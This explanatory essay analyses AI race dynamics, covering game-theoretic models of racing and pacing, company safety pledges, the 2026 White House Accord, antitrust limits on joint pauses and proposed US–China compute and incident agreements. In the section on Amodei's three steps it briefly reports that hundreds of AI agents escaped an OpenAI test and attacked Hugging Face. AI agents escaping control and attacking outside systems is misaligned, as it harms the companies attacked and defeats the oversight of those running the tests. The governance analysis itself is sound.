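When news arrives faster than the critical rate, the remaining problem is that each firm would rather stop second, so both may keep going for a while after reaching the ceiling. But the advantage of stopping second lasts only until the rival finds out. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the average detection lag.

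### Trust, and why faster news can hurt

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational and will stop if it sees a good reason to. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, either firm may be of a type that never stops. A company whose leaders dismiss the danger would behave much like this. Trust here is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

The effect of trust depends on two ways of stopping. Firms can stop together at an agreed date, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Stopping first usually requires more trust, because the firm is exposed until its rival reacts. With the same values as before and an average lag of two years, the results fall into three zones:

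| Trust in the rival | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, but endless racing is also an equilibrium |
| Above about 17% | A firm may be willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows |

When firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. Breaking an agreement to stop together also becomes less risky. A firm that doubts its rival can keep going past the agreed date and stop only once it has proof that the rival has stopped. This plan is dangerous if proof takes years but tempting if it takes months. However, both firms can reason this way, and neither will stop if both wait for the other.

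Suppose that trust is about 8 percent. Rational firms can then stop together if the average lag is longer than about 28 months. If the lag is between about seven and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about seven months. Better monitoring that cut the lag from three years to one year would therefore make matters worse. Cutting it further to six months would undo only a little of the harm, because in the model the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 90 percent.

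More trust helps much more than faster news. With an average lag of six months and trust of 50 percent, the same upper limit is below 1 percent. However, all these figures assume a hazard so high that racing is close to suicidal. If the hazard were 0.6, a firm with a six-month average lag would need trust of about 19 percent before it might stop first, compared with 8 percent at a hazard of 1. The warning about partial improvements in monitoring is worth taking seriously, but in this example it applies only when firms are almost sure their rivals will never stop.

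### Hidden progress inside a company

Real companies can slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum of 1 and change it whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below that maximum. The firms are in danger only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research.

The two most important patterns of behaviour are racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety waits for safety and its rival to catch up, and both firms then advance at speed g with no risk. Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race as unattractive as the actual one, where danger may grow as capability moves further ahead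 of safety.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cut-offs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The lower cut-off is the extra growth in profits that both firms get if they race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, they prefer to race. The upper cut-off is the growth that a single firm gives up if it slows while its rival races. If the hazard is larger than that, a leader gains by slowing for a while, even on its own. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, so it encourages restraint as well as making models safer.

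Between the cut-offs, the firms would both be better off pacing, but each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the firm and racing is worth 0.3448 (in units of its initial profit), so it races. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had a similar structure. If players could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, it would be an equilibrium for both to choose Safe, and also for both to choose Unsafe, whenever the maximum risk was between about 52 and 92 percent. Two of the three groups, at 60 and 90 percent, were in that range, which may partly explain why they behaved so similarly.

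Secrecy enters when each firm develops models internally and reveals them only after a fixed lag, L. A firm that has promised to pace can then race for that long before its rival sees anything wrong. By the time the rival responds, the cheat has a lead of L(1 − g), and because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed, a cheat that keeps racing keeps the lead. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a limit, L*. (Fudenberg and Koh prove this for cases where the hazard never rises above the upper cut-off.)

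The limit can be very sensitive to how dangerous the technology is. For illustration, if α is 0.5, β 0.25, g 0.5 and the discount rate 0.3 a year (these are not Fudenberg and Koh's values), the cut-offs are hazards of 12.5 and 25 percent a year. The longest lag at which pacing can continue is then about four and a half years if the hazard is constant at 20 percent, 14 months at 15 percent, and less than three months at 13 percent. Firms that see the danger as only slightly greater than the benefit of racing would therefore need to learn of each other's internal progress almost immediately.

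Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator based inside the company. But in their version with a lag, joint racing is an equilibrium however short the lag, so disclosure can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it. They also assume that a new system creates profit and danger only once its developer deploys it. Since using a system internally can also do damage, hidden racing is probably more dangerous than it is in their model.

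### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its conduct

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, study developers who learn how strong their rivals are but cannot respond to what those rivals then do. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms know they start level, but neither knows whether the other has stopped. Learning that a rival is close can provoke a race, whereas learning that a rival has stopped gives a firm a reason to stop. Armstrong and colleagues anticipated part of this, warning in a footnote that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

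This suggests that monitoring should reveal how companies behave but as little as possible about their capability. Inspectors might confirm, for example, that a company has stayed within an agreed limit on training, without publishing how good its models are. Behavior and capability cannot be fully separated, however. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm learns that its rival has broken an agreement only by seeing the rival's capability, so hiding capability would also hide cheating.

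The harm from revealing strength may also be limited by now. Public benchmarks already show that several companies are close to the lead, so the motive to cut corners against a close rival exists without any new disclosure. Outsiders mostly cannot see whether a company has a much better model in reserve or whether it has really slowed down. This is a judgment about the present industry, not a result from the formal models described here, none of which combines uncertainty about rivals' strength with delays in learning what rivals are doing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium, but it leaves uncertainty about the capability gap and races with more than two players to future work.

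### Watching many rivals at once

Secrecy is harder to deal with when there are more developers, even if each is fairly easy to observe. Suppose a company has ten rivals and a 90 percent chance of observing each one reliably, independently of the others. Its chance of observing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, compared with 81 percent if it had only two rivals. To have a 90 percent chance of observing all ten, it would need about a 99 percent chance for each.

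The wait to learn that every rival has stopped also grows with the number of rivals. If ten rivals all stop on the same day and news of each stop arrives independently at a rate of 2 a year, the average wait for news of any one stop is six months, but the average wait for the last is almost 18 months. The chance that all ten stops are known within a year is only 23 percent. Fudenberg and Koh extend their argument to many firms only for stops that everyone sees immediately, so their results do not show how such a wait would affect a larger group.

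The 35 percent figure depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. If one monitoring system covered every company, it would tend to succeed or fail for all of them together, and the chance of observing all ten could be well above 35 percent. A company may not need to watch all ten either, since a developer that is years behind puts little pressure on the leader. But a company can decide not to watch a rival only if it knows the rival exists and roughly how far behind it is.

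## Agreements among companies

AI companies can promise to take precautions or slow down even if no government compels them, but each will keep its promise only while that serves it better than cheating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: a developer trusts its rivals to cooperate, gains a lot if everyone cooperates, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little if it cheats while others cooperate, and expects a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

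All five fit into one inequality. Let p be the probability, in one developer's view, that its rival will cooperate. Its payoff is C if both cooperate, E if it cooperates alone, D if it cheats alone, and M if neither cooperates. It should cooperate if

pC + (1 − p)E > pD + (1 − p)M.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's payoff is 10 if both companies cooperate (C), 8 if it cheats while its rival cooperates (D), 2 if both cheat (M) and 0 if it cooperates alone (E). Cooperating is then the better choice only if the developer is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. If inspections would expose cheating early and cut D to 4, the threshold falls to 25 percent. But if D is higher than C, and cooperating alone is the worst outcome, the developer does better by cheating however sure it is that its rival will cooperate.

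Common standards, such as an agreed set of tests before release, should be the easiest agreements to sustain. They take little time, so a company loses little by following them, whether or not its rivals do. A conditional promise ("we will slow down if they do") protects a company from slowing alone, but no company slows down if each waits for the others. Shared evaluators, outside experts who examine several companies, can increase trust and make cheating less profitable. A coordinated pause is the hardest to sustain because the reward for cheating grows with every month it lasts. It should hold only if companies fear what would happen without it, can check on each other and have no close rival outside the agreement.

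### From common standards to conditional promises

The first agreements were easy to make. In July 2023, seven American companies made promises on safety, security and trust, which the Biden White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. That month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members work on testing methods and share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the forum does not limit what they build.

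In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI signed. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others.

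In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic counterpart to the Seoul commitments. Both documents call for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and for openness about what models can do. According to Singer, the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one, because the wording is very similar and in places identical. Developers in the two countries made much the same promises, but mostly not to each other, and neither document lets one group inspect the other.

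Anthropic had also promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is unsurprising given the conditions Askell and colleagues describe, since a company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing and cannot count on anyone to follow.

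By June, Anthropic was offering a conditional promise instead. Its research institute said in an essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (discussed in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). According to the essay, well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, confirm that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A day earlier, OpenAI had taken a different position, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

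Employees at the leading American companies then asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* describes their open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter does not yet ask anyone to slow down. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

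Some signatories wanted more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The organisers may have asked for tools first because an earlier letter had failed to bring about a pause. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to human survival, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

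### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, hundreds of AI agents had escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

His first step is for each company to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how this could work. A model that showed a certain dangerous capability, such as breaking into software unaided, would have to pass set safety checks before its developer could release it or develop it further.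 Companies could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others check what the company is doing but does not slow it down.

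The other leaders mostly agreed, with reservations, but only OpenAI's Sam Altman took on a new obligation. He wrote that he agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk said Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the dangers of internal deployment, and it would widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can see. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg instead implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of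 a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, pacing and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one. Anthropic also slowed down slightly in the autumn, postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a political website, adds that the company adopted a 14-day version of the wait and paused general releases of new frontier models. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

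Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The frontier has been advancing by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so six weeks equals roughly 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in one model's score. Anthropic could therefore accept the delay without any agreement. The delay is real evidence that the company is willing to give up some time, but weak evidence that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position.

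### What the Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest agreement so far among American developers. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It makes no new law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Officials and the companies agreed on dates for these commitments on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

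| Commitment | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and behaviour in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
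| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls, receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim to" meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines are in an odd order. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the one for minimum standards for the controls, so the auditors may begin without a settled standard to apply. The board committees' compliance reviews are due the same day as the standards.

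The signatories also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company could therefore pass a different test. The Accord also carries no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

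The Accord is also weak as an agreement between rivals, because the auditors report to the company's own board and none of the four commitments requires the company to show its rivals the results. The Accord may make a careless company more careful, but it gives rivals little new reason to trust that company. It also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the race stays as fast as before.

### When a joint pause could be illegal

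An agreement to slow AI development might break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering justifications, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

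The wording and structure of a deal therefore matter. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow capability development together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is much easier to defend, but it leaves each company free to develop capabilities as fast as it likes.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) offers a more detailed design. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. Work resumes once researchers have investigated the danger and the developers have met agreed safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions. The legal risks in the table are based on Felstead's analysis.

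| Version | What makes developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, because a court might condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Contracts with one auditor that tests everyone's models | Lower than for a joint agreement, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
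| Legal requirement | A law | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

To trust each other, companies need firm promises, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but each of these would help a plaintiff prove that a potentially illegal agreement exists. Embedded evaluators avoid most of this problem because a company can admit them without making an agreement with its rivals.

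Safety may be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the potential harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. However, a company would risk years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal enforcement decisions.

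Fear of antitrust law can discourage cooperation even where it would be legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports such concerns inside the leading companies and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on permissible safety work. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance would help with shared testing, but it would not stop private lawsuits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research partial protection, but a pact to do less research hardly fits the act's purpose.

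A pause probably needs more government involvement. Amodei's essay suggests official mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk praised the idea. Finance also offers a precedent for protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix commission rates because a federal agency supervised them. That protection depended on the agency's authority over the exchanges, and no agency would have such authority over a purely private AI body.

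Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, but considers it the least likely to come soon. An exemption from American antitrust law would not exempt companies from competition law in other countries. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development", although it allows exceptions.

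### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Competition law exists because companies often describe agreements that enrich them as good for the public, and critics say pacing is another example. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies while established ones could afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he called for restraint.

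Amodei replies that he does not want companies to govern themselves. He thinks regulation works best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In his second essay, he says that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas and should not shield companies from liability for harm. Felstead wants room for safety agreements but also opposes a general exemption, and would allow only a narrow one with conditions against ordinary collusion.

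The charge that safety agreements shut out competitors is stronger against some measures than others. Audits and risk reports have fixed costs, which weigh most heavily on small companies. A limit on how fast frontier AI advances mainly restrains the leaders and gives followers time to catch up, so it is poorly suited to shutting them out. It could still enrich the leaders as a group by letting them spend less on competing with each other and sell existing models for longer. An antitrust exemption that covered development speed and safety checks but excluded prices, customers and hiring would reduce the opportunity for abuse but not remove it.

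Karpf's other objection is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about Amodei's article, Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. A company that invited evaluators in can ask them to leave, though this would damage its reputation. The threat of that damage may be enough to sustain inexpensive precautions, but probably not a pause that loses billions of dollars in revenue.

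### Developers outside the agreements

| Arrangement | Main participants | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (as of 2025) | xAI, Chinese developers |
| Seoul commitments | Most leading American companies, Z.ai | DeepSeek and most other Chinese developers |
| Chinese commitments | DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies | American developers |
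| Pledges to admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers |
| The Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, Chinese developers |

A company's absence from an agreement matters most if the company is close enough to the lead to gain from others' restraint. Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Their absence weakens the Accord's claim to cover the industry, but neither company was among the leading developers in May 2026. Google's absence from the evaluator pledges is more serious because Google competes directly with the two companies that made them. The Accord's requirement for an external auditor only partly makes up for this, since an auditor need not have the same access as an employee.

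Chinese developers are absent from every arrangement that might limit American companies' speed. If they trail by seven months and continue at full speed, the American lead would last seven months if all the American companies halted completely, and 14 months if they developed at half speed. The lead could last longer if Chinese companies rely on American models to train their own, because their progress would then slow too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft or unauthorised copying of models. Companies can guard their own models, but it would take a government to restrict exports or to secure a promise from Beijing to slow down in return.

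## Agreements among governments

A government can bind every developer on its territory and bargain with other governments over what foreign developers do. It can also exempt a pause from competition law, restrict exports of chips, and use its intelligence services to look for cheating. But governments have the same motive to race as companies do.

### Which states have to take part

An agreement to slow frontier development needs both the United States and China, because the United States would lose its lead if it paused alone for long. Even if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

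By a rough calculation, a country outside the agreement would need about 145,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the world's stock, to match Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. This assumes the chips run at 40 percent of full speed. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, which would reduce the number of chips to about 16,000 after two years. The country would still need skilled staff and access to the better methods.

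A deal between two countries is the easiest to negotiate and monitor, since each side has only one main rival. But these two countries could also gain the most from cheating. Each has the chips and researchers to build a lead quickly, and no stronger country exists to make it stop.

A small group of governments that controls the chip supply chain could restrain other countries without their consent. A few factories produce almost all advanced AI chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), only a handful of suppliers make the memory and the lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) that the factories need. However, every member of the group would earn money from exports, and so would have a motive to ignore sales that reach prohibited buyers. The group also could not recall chips that its members had already sold. If it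 consisted of American allies, the main holdout would be China, whose models are only months behind the best.

Even a near-universal treaty could leave too many countries outside it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea, a former member, has them too. Scher and colleagues think that a single artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, the nuclear treaty's record would count as a failure. Broad treaties also take a long time to negotiate. Even the START treaty on nuclear arms, which had only two parties, took nine years of intermittent talks.

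These approaches can be combined. Barnett suggests that the United States and China could agree first and then bring in their allies. Both papers propose using control of the chip supply against states that stay out. Barnett warns that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, or if more states stopped siding with either power.

### Incident alerts and limits on training

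The main proposals differ in how much they demand and in who would check compliance.

| Design | Rule | Members | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Warn the other side of serious AI incidents | United States and China | Nobody |
| Compute threshold | No training run above a set amount of compute | Ideally every state with large data centres | International inspectors |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Halt progress towards superintelligence by limiting training, chips and research | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | A technical body, plus each power's own intelligence services |
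| Single national project | One government controls all frontier development in its country | One state | The project's own board and auditors |
| Joint international project | States develop advanced AI together | The United States, China and partners | The partners, from inside |

Incident notification is the least demanding kind of agreement. It is meant to keep an accident or misunderstanding from turning into a crisis, for example if one country's AI agents break into the other's computers and the victim mistakes it for an attack. But governments can only report incidents they know about, and Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The Accord does not require such reporting either. Beijing has more power over its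 companies but divides it among several agencies, and many of China's best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models.

Lee and Hedlin recommend domestic reforms, including binding tests and independent auditors in the United States and a clearer division of labour in China. Even with these reforms, either government could conceal an embarrassing incident. This is less of a problem for an alert system than for a limit on development, because a government that fears retaliation for an accident has its own reason to report it.

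A compute threshold would restrict development itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium based on such a threshold, drawing partly on the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

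A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in about four years. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold, which would shorten this to little more than a year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The alternative is to slow the research that makes training more efficient.

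### The draft agreement with research limits

Scher and colleagues propose to do both. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so the limit is well below the current frontier. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

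The draft would also require each country to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites open to inspection within 120 days. The largest cluster allowed outside those sites, running at 40 percent of full speed, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Several small clusters working together could get there faster, so the definition of a cluster also covers chips that are connected by fast links or that share a job. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because even a small share of all chips could be enough for a secret project.

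The most unusual part of the proposal by Scher and colleagues is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect. Approved training runs could use only methods from an official list. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research. They propose using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what those people are doing.

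An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that coordinates inspections. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing. The council would approve challenge inspections, which one country demands when it suspects another of a violation. Because the council decides by consensus, either power could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates for this by leaving both free to gather their own intelligence. Taiwan could take part without signing, just as it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

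Critics could object that a state able to track chips and question researchers could also use those powers against its citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk but consider a race worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to others because it compares the draft with an unregulated race and not with milder regulation.

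A more practical weakness is that the agreement would leave the chips intact, so a government that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. If the chip industry were dismantled instead, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

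### Whether governments can wait

Barnett, who also helped to write the draft agreement, argues that if governments wait for clearer evidence of danger, they may no longer be able to act once they have it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would therefore have to monitor the use of far smaller clusters. Governments could not rely on deleting the model, because nobody can yet prove to a rival that no copies remain. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

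Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five almost impossible to reverse. Those five are the development of more efficient training methods, the development of entirely new approaches to AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can survive without human help. He rates six others difficult to reverse, including the wide distribution of chips and the spread of chip factories. Political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspections, are mostly easier to undo.

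These ratings are one researcher's judgments. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, which makes waiting risky but also means that nobody can show how little time is left. He recommends that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, pay for research on monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do. These measures are easier to accept than a halt because they would be useful under many kinds of regulation.

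One of those measures, proposed by Barnett, would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing from large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to find, but a significant drawback is that small companies and universities would depend more on a few cloud providers, some of which are their competitors.

### A single project instead of many

Governments could also reduce the number of developers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might run one project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. By using the Act to claim the chips needed for frontier training, the government might in effect ban such training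 elsewhere without nationalising any company. It is disputed whether the law would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

In this design, a board of technical experts would have legal authority to stop the training of a new model. Staff could also trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Another unit would develop ways to verify compliance with a future international agreement, including controls built into chips. A government project might also protect its model weights better than companies can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report for the claim that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing their weights.

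A national project could also intensify the race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American crash programme could prompt China to start. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's leaders stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly and turn to diplomacy, but this would be difficult for a government that had founded the project to win a race. Chinese officials also could not see whether a board inside a classified project had any real power.

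A joint international project would deal with the rivalry more directly. If American and Chinese researchers worked on the same models, neither country would have to fear the other pulling ahead with them. Scher and colleagues reject this as a first step because nobody knows how to make superintelligence reliably do what people intend, and sharing the work would not solve that problem. A supporter could reply that a project without rivals can go slowly. Scher and colleagues do list a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose. A partner could still learn the methods, copy the weights and leave, so even a joint project would need to look for secret work outside it.

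### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have so far taken up only the least demanding of these designs. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump then hosted the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington, where they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

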